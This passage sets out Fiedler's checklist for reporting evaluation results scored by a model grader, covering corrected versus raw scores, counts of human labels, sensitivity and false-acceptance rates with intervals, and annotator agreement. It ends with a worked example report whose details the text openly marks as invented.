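Fiedler proposes a checklist for reports that use a model grader. A report should state whether the score is raw or corrected, and by which method. It should state how many human labels were used and whether they are for the tested model's answers or another model's. It should also give s, f and s − f, with confidence intervals, and explain what the interval around the score includes. A report comparing two models should also give the difference between their values of s − f. If these figures look bad, researchers should make a weaker claim rather than pick the method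 with the most favourable result.

The evidence on human disagreement adds two items: who the annotators were, and how often they agreed before anyone settled their differences. For the worked example with 300 human labels, a sufficient report could be this short:

> Accuracy is 69.7 percent (95% interval 66.0 to 73.3), estimated by prediction-powered inference from 2,000 machine verdicts and 300 human labels on this model's answers. The interval accounts for sampling error in both the verdicts and the labels. The grader alone gave 67.0 percent. Among the 300 labelled answers, it accepted 190 of the 205 correct ones and 7 of the 95 wrong ones. Two graduate students labelled each of the 300 independently, seeing the reference answer but not the grader's verdict. They agreed on 282, and a third student settled the rest.

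The details about the students are invented, as are the 2,000 verdicts. The counts let readers work out s and f and apply a different correction. Readers can also see that another model with a graded score of 69 percent, and no human labels of its own, has not been shown to be better.
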